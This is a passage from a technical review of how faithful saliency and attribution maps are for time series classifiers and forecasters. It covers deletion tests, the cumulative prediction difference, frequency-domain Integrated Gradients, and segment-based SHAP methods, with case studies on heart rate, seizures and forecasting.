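$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a, b),$$

which is simply the score of the worse class. On FordA with InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, IG averaged 0.173, but its adjusted score was 0.000. One class must therefore have scored about 0.35 and the other nothing.

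The same thing happened on FordB, a similar dataset. With InceptionTime and occlusion, series from one class hardly responded to any of the named replacements, while those from the other responded strongly but unevenly. The effect may also explain why, in an earlier benchmark of 16 replacements, the predicted label changed for no more than 60% of the series in most datasets.

The score also depended on which constant replaced the deleted points. For IG with ResNet on the Wafer dataset, the adjusted score was 0.007 with zeros and −0.202 with −1. Someone who tried only −1 might have concluded that the map ranked points in reverse order of importance for one of the classes.

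This study could not show whether the maps were worse for one class, because the correct maps were unknown. A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used artificial series of 150 time points, each with one feature planted at a random position in noise. The feature was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In each dataset, both classes contained the same type of feature, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1. The four features and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

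The researchers tested gradients, IG and occlusion on the same two networks and gave every map two scores. The first measured how well the map recovered the planted points, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect map. The second was the degradation score, with points replaced by zeros or noise. The maps scored better on class 1 for recovery in seven of the eight datasets, but better on class 0 for degradation in six of them.

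The table shows one of the clearest reversals, for occlusion maps of a ResNet that had to distinguish weak sine waves from strong ones.

| Test | Class 0, weak wave | Class 1, strong wave |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of planted points | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Deletion with zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The two scores were also nearly unrelated for individual series. Their average rank correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

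Deletion disturbed the weak class more than the strong class, which is surprising because deleting parts of a strong wave should make it resemble a weak one. This suggests that the replacements did something other than weaken the wave, perhaps adding jumps that pushed the network toward the strong class.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the planted points are also an imperfect standard, and their study covers only single-channel series and three general-purpose methods. It therefore doesn't establish which test is wrong, but it shows that a good deletion score isn't enough to conclude that a method has found the features that distinguish the classes.

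### When opposing contributions cancel

*TIMING* gives the strongest evidence that researchers have mismeasured time-point saliency. It argues that older deletion tests penalise maps for correctly finding points that work against the prediction. Many tests delete all the top points at once and compare the output before and after, so opposite effects cancel out.

Suppose four points contribute +0.4, −0.4, +0.1 and +0.1 to an output. A map that correctly ranks them by size puts the first two at the top. If a tester deletes both at once, the output doesn't change, and the map appears worthless. A poor map that ranks the two small contributions first scores better, because deleting them changes the output by 0.2.

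The paper's remedy is to delete one point at a time and add up the changes, whatever their direction. It calls the result the cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

$F$ is the list of class probabilities, and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-scored points. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. In the example with a single output, the correct ranking now scores 0.8 after two deletions and the poor one scores 0.2. A companion measure deletes the lowest-scored points first, so a small total is better.

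The table compares the older and newer measures for a network that predicts whether a patient in MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive care records, will die. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask over the time points for each series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after deleting 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
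| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| IG, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| IG, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Ranking the same IG scores with their signs, so that the points supporting the prediction came first, made IG the best method on the older measure. On CPD, ordinary IG did far better than the newer explainers designed for time series. In a separate comparison with 20% of the points deleted, ContraLSP ranked first of fourteen methods on the older measure and last on CPD.

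The paper also changes IG itself. Ordinary IG shrinks the whole series towards zero, so the proportions between its values stay the same all the way, and the half-shrunken series may look like nothing in the training data. TIMING shrinks randomly chosen segments and leaves the rest at their real values:

$$x(\alpha) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the points to be shrunk and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies point by point. Each score is an average over many masks. To save time, the method draws a new mask at every step of the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for each mask. With this change, the method no longer satisfies completeness, so the scores may not add up to the difference in output.

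On six real datasets, TIMING had the highest CPD when zeros replaced the deleted points. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 1% on Freezer, well within the margin of error, to 110% on Boiler. Plain IG already achieved most of the gain over earlier time series explainers. On MIMIC-III, TIMING's segments raised IG's score only from 0.342 to 0.366.

CPD has its own weaknesses. It adds up the changes in the output as points are deleted, rather than comparing the final output with the original, so erratic responses to unrealistic inputs also raise the total. The paper warns that a method could inflate its score by alternating supporting and opposing points. Deleting many supporting points in a row soon stops having any effect because a probability can't fall below zero, whereas alternating keeps changing the output.

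The choice of "off" value also remains a problem. When the researchers replaced points with averages instead of zeros, IG's CPD on MIMIC-III fell from 0.342 to 0.172, a much larger drop than the difference between IG and TIMING.

On artificial data, the deletion test again ranked the methods differently from the test of how well they recovered the planted points. On the Switch-Feature dataset, ContraLSP scored 0.851 for recall of the planted points and TIMING scored 0.434, but TIMING had the higher CPD, at 0.208 against 0.158. The paper takes this to mean that ContraLSP is better at describing the data and TIMING is better at describing the model. That is plausible, but it assumes that CPD is the right measure of what the model uses.

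These results are a good answer to the complaint that saliency methods pick the wrong time points, because they suggest that IG was finding influential points all along. They are not evidence for or against the unit claim or the mechanism claim.

### Thirty grocery forecasts

Deletion tests also support time-point scores in forecasting. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained a convolutional network on 174,685 series of daily grocery sales to predict the next 16 days of sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. For 30 randomly chosen series, he compared deleting and inserting time points in order of importance with doing so in random order.

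The ranked order did better on both tests. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and neither is likely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$ and $p < 0.01$). Four repetitions with different background samples gave similar results.

The gaps varied a lot from series to series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the ranking would do worse than random order on nearly one series in five in the deletion test and on more than one in four in the insertion test. Kechyn cautions that the result holds for the population and not for every forecast, but a shop manager who wants to know why the model predicted a particular number needs the ranking to be right for that one forecast.

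SHAP scores of opposite sign could also cancel when added up. For a product that was almost always on promotion, they could sum to nearly zero, as if the model ignored promotions. Kechyn therefore measured the effect of each group of inputs by revealing the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and the promotions one after another and recording how the forecast changed. The order can affect the result if the groups interact.

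The most informative finding about what the model had learned came from comparing its average forecasts with actual sales, not from the scores. Kechyn averaged the forecasts for 300 series by day of the week and found that the model had captured the shape of the weekly cycle, with a correlation of 0.78, but made its peaks and troughs too small. A deletion test on individual days would not have shown this.

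### The same moment in overlapping windows

Monitoring systems usually apply a model to a window that slides along the recording, so the same moment appears in many windows and gets a new saliency score in each. Balestra and colleagues call the maps inconsistent if two moments swap places in the ranking from one window to the next. Their experiment with shifted recordings, described earlier, found close agreement for an LSTM and almost none for a transformer.

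The LSTM's consistency is less impressive than it looks because the network relied mostly on the last time steps, so the maps marked those wherever the recording was. On the electricity data, maps from feature permutation, which shuffles values between series, had an average agreement of 0.94, but their highest-scored cells covered at most 4% of the actual recording. Cells picked at random would have covered about 15%.

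Inconsistency isn't always an error either. For example, the model that computes the slope over five time points outputs 1 at every position along a series that rises by 1 at every step. The IG score of the sample with value 5 still changes as the window moves. With a zero baseline, the score is 1.0 when the sample enters the window as its last point, then 0.5, 0, −0.5 and finally −1.0. These scores are all correct, but they reflect the sample's position in the window rather than anything that happened at that moment.

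*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes measuring how much the scores drift between consecutive time steps, on the assumption that explanations should change smoothly if the data do. Such measures would penalize even a perfectly accurate map of the slope model, because the scores in that map drift.

Combining the maps is difficult too. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) considers models that update their prediction at every time step, with a new map for each prediction. For one patient, 48 hourly predictions from 20 measurements with two possible outcomes produce $48 \times 48 \times 20 \times 2 = 92{,}160$ scores. The paper finds no clear way to combine the maps over time, so a lasting change in the patient's condition may be hard to see.

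### Benchmarks without a winner

Researchers have also measured qualities other than stability and deletion. In a 2022 benchmark, since revised, Löffler and colleagues ran 729 experiments with six measures, which were largely unrelated to each other. One of them, the sanity check, replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and tests whether the map changes. Gradients, IG, LIME and Kernel SHAP passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, often produced similar maps for the trained and randomised networks.

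Even their two versions of the deletion test ranked the methods differently. One replaced the highest-scored points individually, and the other replaced a whole stretch around the top point. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the first version but did comparatively poorly in the second, which favours maps that mark one continuous region. IG was below average in the first version, although it later did well in *TIMING*.

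Mercier and colleagues likewise found that no method was best overall. Methods that alter the input needed fewer points to restore predictions, while gradient methods were faster. A method's rank depends on the measure, so a claim that one method is more faithful than another means little without details of the test and the replacement value.

### A frequency detector passes the test

A saliency map can do well in a deletion test and still reveal little about the model. The earlier model that measures the power of one slow wave is a simple example. Replacing 100 samples with zeros in a window of 1,000 has the following effect.

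| Samples deleted | Power remaining |
|---|---|
| 100 highest-scored | 64% |
| 100 at random | 81% |
| 100 lowest-scored | 99.7% |

The map clearly beats random order, but nothing in the test result would tell a reader that the model measures a frequency.

Deletion curves can sometimes show a little more than the map. Of the three models with identical maps at (1, 1, 1), the sum falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 as points are deleted one by one, while three times the product falls from 3 to 0 at the first deletion. But the sum of squares has the same curve as the sum, so the test can't distinguish those two.

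*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of image models, describes deletion and insertion as measures of how the output responds to the input, and examines the hidden computation separately. Passing a deletion test is good evidence that the highlighted points matter to the output, at least with the chosen replacement, but finding out why they matter takes a different kind of experiment.

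## Heart, brain and forecasting models explained by frequency, source and trend

If a model measures a frequency, a map of time points can't show which frequency it is, even if the map does well in a deletion test. One remedy is to score frequencies, or other features that specialists already use, instead of time points. Training a new model on those features wouldn't explain the original one, so researchers have looked for ways to score these features for a model that still takes time points as input.

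### An inverse transform in front of the model

Suppose a transform $T$ turns a series $x$ into other features $z$, such as frequencies, and its inverse $T^{-1}$ turns them back into the series. An analyst can place the inverse in front of the trained model, as in the uncertainty test for saliency maps, and treat the two together as a new model:

$$g(z) = f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

When $z = T(x)$, $g$ outputs exactly $f(x)$. The trained weights stay the same and the network still receives time points, but a saliency method applied to $g$ scores the features in $z$.

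Kechris and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients (IG) to $g$ and call the result cross-domain IG. With $\hat z = T(x')$ as the transformed baseline, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\hat z + \alpha(z-\hat z)} (z_i - \hat z_i)\right] d\alpha .$$

The formula takes the real part and multiplies by 2 because Fourier coefficients are complex numbers. Each coefficient $z_i = p_i + jq_i$ consists of two real numbers, and the formula adds their IG scores. For real-valued features, it reduces to ordinary IG applied to $g$. Completeness holds in both cases.

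The values 3, 1, −1, 1 from the start of this report are the sum of a constant 1 and a wave with the values 2, 0, −2, 0. In this example, the model subtracts the third value from the first, which gives 4, and the baseline is zero.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Time-domain score | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Part due to the constant | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
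| Part due to the wave | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The time-domain map makes the first point look three times as important as the third, although the model gives both the same weight. The frequency map assigns all 4 units to the wave and none to the constant, which is correct because raising the whole series would not change the output.

The last two rows also show a shortcut. Each time-domain score is a slope multiplied by a value, and each value is a sum of components. Multiplying a component's values by the same slopes and adding the results gives that component's score. This works for any linear transform, because a straight path from the baseline to the input stays straight after the transform. As long as no time point equals its baseline value, the frequency map can be computed from the time-domain map and the recording without running the model again. The frequency map regroups the same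 measurements of the model in a way that few people could manage by looking at a plot.

### Five related methods

The idea is older than cross-domain IG. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, added the inverse Fourier transform to a network as an extra first layer. They combined it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. If $R_t$ is the score of time point $t$, and $|X_k|$ and $\varphi_k$ are the size and angle of a Fourier coefficient, the frequency score is

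$$R_k = \frac{|X_k|}{n}\sum_t \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{n} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_t}{x_t}.$$

This is the shortcut from the table, with $R_t/x_t$ in place of the slope. Kechris and colleagues show that for the Fourier transform, cross-domain IG is equivalent to combining IG with a virtual inspection layer.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their method on a deliberate fault. They added low-frequency noise to every recording of a spoken "zero" and trained a network to recognise digits. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The time-domain map differed from that of a normal network mainly by marking the silence before and after the word. This was a clue, but the frequency map was more specific. It attributed the prediction to frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

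Their conclusion about heartbeats is less certain. For one normal beat, the time-domain map highlighted the QRS complex, while the frequency map gave a large score to the signal's mean (its zero-frequency component). The mean scored higher than any other frequency in 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the mean instead of the signs cardiologists use. But a component's score grows with its size, so a large mean can score highly even if the network uses only the QRS complex. A more direct test would be to shift whole recordings up or down and check whether the output changes.

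Rezaei and Liu generalised the approach with a wrapper that works with any reversible transform and existing saliency methods. Two of their transforms address the baseline problem. The min-zero space subtracts the lowest value from the series and stores it in an extra slot, so −1, −1, 2, 0 becomes 0, 0, 3, 1 with −1 stored at the end. For electricity use, zero then means the lowest level in the recording, which usually occurs when an appliance is off. The difference space keeps the first value and replaces each later value with its change from the previous one. The series 5, 5, 7, 5 becomes 5, 0, 2, −2, so a flat stretch counts as no signal even if its level is high.

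To check the maps, Rezaei and Liu set all features with non-negligible scores to zero and counted how often the predicted label changed. For a ResNet explained with IG on the FordA sensor recordings, the label changed for 51% of the series when they zeroed time points and 98% when they zeroed frequencies. The 51% probably means that the time-domain map marked nearly every point. Zeroing them all would leave the series almost blank, and if the model gave every blank series the same label, about half the predictions would change in a balanced two-class dataset. On ElectricDevices, a dataset of household electricity use, zeroing time points changed the label every time and zeroing frequencies changed it 98% of the time. The min-zero map was sparser on this dataset, but zeroing the features it marked changed only 75% of the labels.

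These approaches reuse existing saliency methods, most of which need the network's gradients. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) needs only the network's outputs. It adapts RISE, which hides random parts of the input, to frequencies. Each trial removes a random set of frequencies and turns the rest back into a series for the model. On artificial sums of waves, where four known frequencies determined the class, FreqRISE found all the right frequencies even for a network trained on noisy data, while LRP found 64% and IG 52%. The method needs a lot of computation, with 3,000 trials per explanation for the artificial series and 10,000 for speech.

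Removing single frequencies can also damage a signal. In *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024), a recording of the word "one" gained ripples when the researchers kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz and set the rest to zero. FLEXtime therefore splits the series with smooth filters that each pass one frequency band. It then gives each band a weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the smallest total weight at which the weighted sum of the bands still gives the same prediction.

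Brüsch and colleagues applied FLEXtime to a network that classifies sleep stages from brain recordings. For stage N2, the average map had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, bursts of 12 to 14 Hz that specialists use to recognise this stage. For deep sleep, also called slow-wave sleep, the peak was near 2 Hz, as that name suggests. For wakefulness, the map did not show the expected rhythm of 8 to 13 Hz, possibly because the electrode was at the front of the head and this rhythm is strongest at the back. Sleep specialists can name and question these features, which supports the claim about units of explanation.

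FLEXtime doesn't show when a frequency mattered. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) presents XACT, which learns a weight for each combination of moment and frequency. In a test on artificial telephone keypad tones, two frequencies at one moment identified the key and up to four others were decoys. On average, 97% of XACT's two highest-scored combinations were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP. On real recordings, no method was best on every measure.

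| Method | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain IG | Gradients, a baseline and an invertible, differentiable transform | Signed scores that add up to the change in output |
| Virtual inspection layers | A saliency method and an invertible linear transform | Frequency or time-frequency scores, with the time-domain total preserved under LRP |
| Explanation-space wrapper | A reversible transform and an existing saliency method | That method's usual map, in the new features |
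| FreqRISE | Outputs only, but thousands of trials | Scores for frequencies, or for frequencies at each moment |
| FLEXtime | Gradients and a choice of filters | One weight per frequency band, with no timing |
| XACT | Gradients, a time-frequency transform and several settings | One weight per moment and frequency |

### Heart rate from a wrist sensor

The first of Kechris and colleagues' three cases is a network that estimates heart rate from light reflected by the skin of the wrist. In a clean recording, the pulse consists mainly of a wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that frequency. Arm movement adds its own waves. A useful explanation therefore shows whether the network based its estimate on the waves from the heart or those from the arm.

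In one recording, the network's heart-rate estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the frequency map marked the two heart waves, giving more credit to the one at the heart rate. In another, the error was 26.78 beats per minute, and the map marked frequencies unrelated to the heart. The time-domain maps scored individual samples, each of which mixed pulse and movement, so they couldn't show which of the two the network relied on. The second frequency map gives good reason to distrust the estimate, although two recordings can't show how reliable that warning is.

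*KID-PPG* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network, which takes eight-second windows of signal as input. Neighbouring Fourier frequencies in a window of that length are an eighth of a hertz apart, or 7.5 beats per minute. The map can therefore show that the network used the pulse, but not how it estimated the heart rate to within one beat per minute.

Kechris and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on recordings from 15 people, removing the highest-scored features or keeping only those. The table shows how far the estimate moved, in beats per minute. The first column gives the results for the top 3% of features.

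| Test and features | 3.125% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: frequencies ranked by IG | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Removed: time points ranked by IG | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Removed: random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Kept: frequencies ranked by IG | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Kept: time points ranked by IG | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Kept: random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

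Most of the gap between 66.39 and 10.13 could arise even if both maps ranked their features perfectly, because removing the same percentage of samples or frequencies can remove very different amounts of the signal's energy. In a pure wave, 3.125% of the samples hold at most 6.25% of the energy, while a single frequency holds all of it. The energy of a pulse with two main waves is nearly as concentrated in frequency.

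The random control in the paper's appendix partly addresses this objection. Removing random frequencies moved the estimate by only 8.53 beats, so the large effect depends on choosing the right ones. However, most frequencies in a pulse recording have almost no power, so random choices will usually miss the strong ones. A harder control would remove the strongest frequencies regardless of their scores. Brüsch and colleagues used that control when they tested FreqRISE on speech, and FreqRISE's ranking beat it for recognising digits and, when the features were frequencies, also for recognising the speaker's gender. The heart-rate test also has no random control for time points, so it doesn't show whether the time-domain map beats chance.

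The network's training further complicates the result. To teach it to recognise a missing pulse, the developers filtered the heart's frequencies out of some recordings and labelled these recordings with random heart rates between 40 and 300. The best single guess for such a recording is 170. If a person's heart beats 80 times a minute, removing the pulse could therefore move the estimate by 90 beats because the network learned to respond that way. The frequency test is more realistic in one respect, because the network was trained on similar inputs, but the size of the change doesn't measure how strongly the network relied on the pulse.

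The developers used this training because removing a frequency doesn't necessarily remove the information it carried. When they filtered the heart's frequencies out of one person's recordings, two networks trained without such examples still estimated the heart rate with average errors of only 3.33 and 4.11 beats. The filter may have left a detectable gap at the heart rate, or the networks may have used some other cue.

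In the insertion test, with only the top 3.125% of frequencies, the estimate differed from the original by 38 beats on average, compared with 95 for time points and 124 for random frequencies. The frequency ranking is clearly better, but an error of 38 beats would make a heart-rate monitor useless, so the few highest-scored frequencies do not fully account for what the network uses.

### A seizure separated into sources

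An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Independent component analysis (ICA) is used to separate them. It models the recorded channels $X$ as a weighted mixture of sources $S$, so that $X = AS$, and estimates weights $W$ that make the sources $WX$ as statistically independent as possible. Kechris and colleagues used ICA to explain a transformer that detects epileptic seizures.

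In the example, ICA split the recording into 19 components. The first contained most of the seizure, a repeating pattern of spikes and waves at about 4.5 Hz, and received most of the credit. The next four received a little, components dominated by muscle activity received none, and the last one counted slightly against a seizure. The time-domain map scored every moment in every channel, and the seizure's rhythm was hard to find in it.

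The deletion test used the first detected seizure in each session. Removing the highest-scored component changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random one. Keeping only the highest-scored component changed the probability by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one. This comparison is fairer than the heart-rate one because each trial removes or keeps exactly one component, though components can still differ in strength.

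The two results suggest that the top component was nearly sufficient for the detection but not necessary. Without it, the average probability shifted by less than a fifth, so the other components must usually have held enough evidence for the network. The map gives neurologists a component they can recognise, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the 4.5 Hz rhythm, the shape of the spikes or the size of the waves.

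### A forecast separated into trend and season

The third case is TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. Kechris and colleagues gave it an artificial series of 512 time points that combined exponential growth with a repeating wave. They used STL, a standard smoothing procedure, to divide the series into a trend and a seasonal part. The inverse transform is addition.

The forecast for the next time point was off by only 0.2. The scores were 7.5 units for the trend and −1.96 for the season, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the error grew to 2.14, with the trend's share 21% too small and the seasonal share off by about 5%. Kechris and colleagues conclude that TimesFM gives the trend too little weight in long forecasts. The time-domain map mostly marked the last few time points, which shows that recent values mattered but not what was wrong with the forecast.

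The diagnosis locates the error, but it doesn't show that TimesFM represents trend and season separately. A model that simply repeats the value from one cycle earlier represents neither, yet its scores would look much like those of TimesFM. Its score for the season would be exactly right, and its score for a rising trend would be too low, because the trend was lower one cycle ago.

Rezaei and Liu explain that when the inverse transform only adds components together, the output has the same slope with respect to every component at a given moment, so gradient methods can distinguish the components only by their sizes. To fix this, they remove each component in turn, measure how much the model's confidence drops, and multiply that component's scores by the drop. For TimesFM, a simpler check is to split the forecast itself into a trend and a seasonal pattern and compare both with the true continuation.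 This would probably reveal the same shortfall without a saliency map.

### Time points against frequencies on standard datasets

Kechris and colleagues also compared their maps with TIMING on five datasets, using TIMING's own deletion measure, the cumulative prediction difference. Each table cell gives the score with averages as replacements, then the score with zeros. Higher scores are better.

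| Dataset | TIMING (time points) | Fourier features | Cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (body movement) | 0.463 / 0.602 | 0.207 / 0.624 | 1.183 / 1.230 |
| Boiler | 1.259 / 1.578 | 1.233 / 1.335 | 1.246 / 1.665 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 0.057 / 0.060 | 0.141 / 0.144 | 0.795 / 0.712 |
| Wafer | 0.674 / 0.674 | 0.772 / 0.772 | 0.244 / 0.647 |
| Freezer | 0.409 / 0.409 | 0.252 / 0.252 | 0.646 / 0.726 |

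Time points outperformed Fourier features in five of the ten comparisons: both for Boiler, both for Freezer, and the one with averages for PAM. Some of these differences are small, but those for Freezer and for PAM with averages are substantial. If frequencies were generally better features for time series, they should have outperformed time points more often, especially since removing a frequency can remove so much of the signal.

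The cepstrum mostly got the highest scores. It is the result of taking the Fourier transform of a series, then the logarithm, and then the inverse Fourier transform. Because of the logarithm, deleting one cepstral coefficient multiplies many frequencies at once, and deleting the first rescales the entire signal. These deletions may change the output more only because they change the input more. Cepstral coefficients also mean little to most people who would have to read the map.

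Results for audio are also mixed, even though frequencies might be expected to have a clear advantage there. Brüsch and colleagues ran a deletion test on spoken digits, where lower scores are better. IG on time points scored 0.121 and FreqRISE on frequencies scored 0.119. Only FreqRISE's time-frequency map was clearly better, at 0.076. Vielhaben and colleagues caution that such tests can't accurately compare different kinds of features, because removing each kind creates different artefacts.

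Small differences between methods that score the same kind of features may mean little. In a later comparison on the same audio dataset, Kechris and colleagues list 0.19 for cross-domain IG on frequencies and 0.252 for IG with a virtual inspection layer. They took the second figure from earlier work. They had shown that the two methods are equivalent, so the gap presumably comes from differences in the experiments.

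Frequency maps also need to be compared with random selections. When Brüsch and colleagues kept only the top 10% of frequencies in heartbeat recordings, the average probability of the correct class was 0.868 with FLEXtime, 0.715 with IG and 0.811 with random frequencies, so IG's map did no better than chance. A very high score can also be misleading. Frehr and colleagues found that the features FreqRISE selected from sleep recordings gave the correct stage an average probability of 0.95, although the network was right only 80% of the time on the full recordings. Selecting features must have made some cases appear clearer than they were.

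### Choosing the transform

All of these methods require someone to decide which features to score. In the heart-rate case, medical knowledge made frequencies an obvious choice, and in the seizure case it suggested separate sources. Brüsch and colleagues write that no existing method can identify the right domain, so experts have to choose it.

Rezaei and Liu suggest that software could compute maps in several domains and automatically pick one, such as the sparsest. This is risky because sparsity can come from the signal instead of the model. An analyst could always construct a transform whose first feature is the recording itself and whose other features are all zero. That first feature would get all the credit, like the single bar for a pure wave, so the map would be perfectly sparse whatever the model computed. ICA carries a mild form of this risk because it derives its components from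 the recordings.

A frequency map can mislead even when frequency is a sensible choice. Specialists recognise sleep stage N2 by its spindles and by K-complexes, which are single large waves. FLEXtime's map for this stage had one peak that matches spindles and another near 3 Hz. The network may have responded to a few K-complexes near 3 Hz, but a reader will naturally take that peak for a continuing rhythm. A time-domain map of the same recordings could help to tell the two apart, since a K-complex occurs at a definite time, unlike a continuing rhythm.

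## Explanations built from segments, named regions and concepts

Frequency maps discard position in time, which is needed to recognise a K-complex or a misshapen heartbeat. Other methods keep position but score units larger than a single time point, such as a stretch of the series or a named part of a heartbeat, or they score properties such as level and trend. These methods provide a test of the claim that single time points are the wrong unit. If the claim is true, larger units should give explanations that are more faithful, more stable or easier to read. Most studies have measured faithfulness and a few have measured stability. Developers have mostly judged ease of reading from their own impression of the plots.

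### Where to cut a series

The simplest larger unit is a segment, a run of neighbouring time points that share one score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compares eight ways of choosing the borders, on five datasets and with four classifiers. Seven look for natural borders, such as a change in the average level, and the eighth cuts the series into equal lengths. The paper measures only faithfulness, using deletion and insertion tests. Equal lengths usually did as well as the other methods or better, and the number of segments mattered more than how the borders were chosen.

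A slice from a heartbeat cut into equal lengths has no more medical meaning than a single time point. If such slices do as well in deletion tests as segments with natural borders, any advantage of segments over time points may come from their size rather than their meaning.

The main exception was a ResNet trained on recordings of star brightness. Three of the methods cut these recordings into very uneven segments. These methods did worse than the others when the test replaced deleted points with random noise, but better when it used the overall mean.

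Segments of unequal length also make it harder to convert segment scores into the time-point scores that deletion tests need. Suppose a segment of 100 points has a Shapley value of 0.5 and a segment of 10 points has 0.4. The long segment ranks first if every point inherits its segment's value. But if each segment's value is divided among its points, those in the long segment get 0.005 each and those in the short one get 0.04, so the short segment ranks first. Dividing usually improved the deletion scores when lengths differed, but a reader who thinks in segments would still consider the long one more important.

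Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, divide the channels as well as the time axis. They group statistically dependent channels, look for moments when a group's behaviour changes, and give each stretch of each group a Shapley value. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scored cells and recorded how much the model's error grew. The table shows the results for three of their four datasets. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

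| Unit that receives a score | Body movement | Electrical transformers | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell (KernelSHAP) | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 |
| Time step, all channels (TimeSHAP) | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 |
| Segment, all channels (SequenceSHAP) | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 |
| Segment of a channel group | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 |

This is fairly direct evidence that explanations built from larger units can be more faithful. However, all the methods had the same limited number of model queries, and KernelSHAP had to spread its queries over 864 cells in the movement data and 12,000 in the heart data. Much of its disadvantage may therefore be sampling error. The comparison also did not include Integrated Gradients (IG), which scores time points without sampling.

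Kim and Park also tested the parts of their method separately on the transformer data. With channel grouping, data-driven borders did better than fixed windows, scoring 25.86 against 23.25. Without grouping, they did worse, at 18.15 against 20.79.

To measure stability, Kim and Park explained one series per dataset ten times with different background examples. KernelSHAP's maps changed most. The new method's maps stayed similar, but methods with simple time windows were also fairly stable. On artificial data, the new method recovered more of the planted patterns than its competitors. Kim and Park acknowledge that these patterns had the same form as their method's units, which may have favoured it.

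### Stretches found with time-point scores

A saliency map can itself supply the borders. Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, assume that time-point scores are accurate but too spiky to read, so they look for stretches where high scores cluster. If $w_i$ is the normalised score of time point $i$, a stretch from $l$ to $r$ qualifies as an "implet" when

$$\sum_{i=l}^{r} |w_i| + 0.1\,(r-l+1) \ge 1,$$

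provided that it has at least three points and covers at most half the series. The method chooses the end point that makes this sum largest. As printed, the sum can only grow as the stretch gets longer, so the longest permitted stretch would always win. Since Meng and colleagues report typical lengths of three points on one dataset, their software presumably uses a different version, perhaps one that keeps the signs of the scores.

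The method then groups similar implets from many recordings and shows one typical shape per group. In hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown, the groups for weekends and weekdays both covered 1 to 6 a.m., when weekend crowds are larger.

Meng and colleagues measured faithfulness on 13 datasets with two convolutional networks. They replaced each implet with a smooth random curve that joined the surrounding signal without a jump, and did the same with random stretches of equal length. Replacing implets almost always reduced accuracy more than replacing random stretches. Shapelets learned from the data often did no better than random stretches, probably because they show what separates the classes rather than what the network uses. *ShapeX* also takes its segments from learned shapelets, but calculates their Shapley values for the model. This can reveal that the model ignores a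 shapelet, but it can't recover a pattern that no shapelet covers.

These results also support time-point saliency, since plain gradients were among the best sources of implets. Implets did poorly on FordA, where the evidence recurs throughout the recording. Replacing one implet had little effect, and even replacing all of them had little effect on the simpler of the two networks. Meng and colleagues conclude that frequency features are hard for any explainer based on subsequences.

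The earlier model that measures the power of a wave shows why. Its scores for one cosine cycle were 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 and 2. Cutting the series into halves gives each half a score of 8, and these scores stay the same if the wave starts a quarter cycle later. The larger units make the map more stable, but it now shows only that the two halves matter equally. Cutting the series into four pairs gives scores of 6, 2, 6 and 2, and the quarter-cycle shift swaps the high and low scores again.

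### Named regions of a heartbeat

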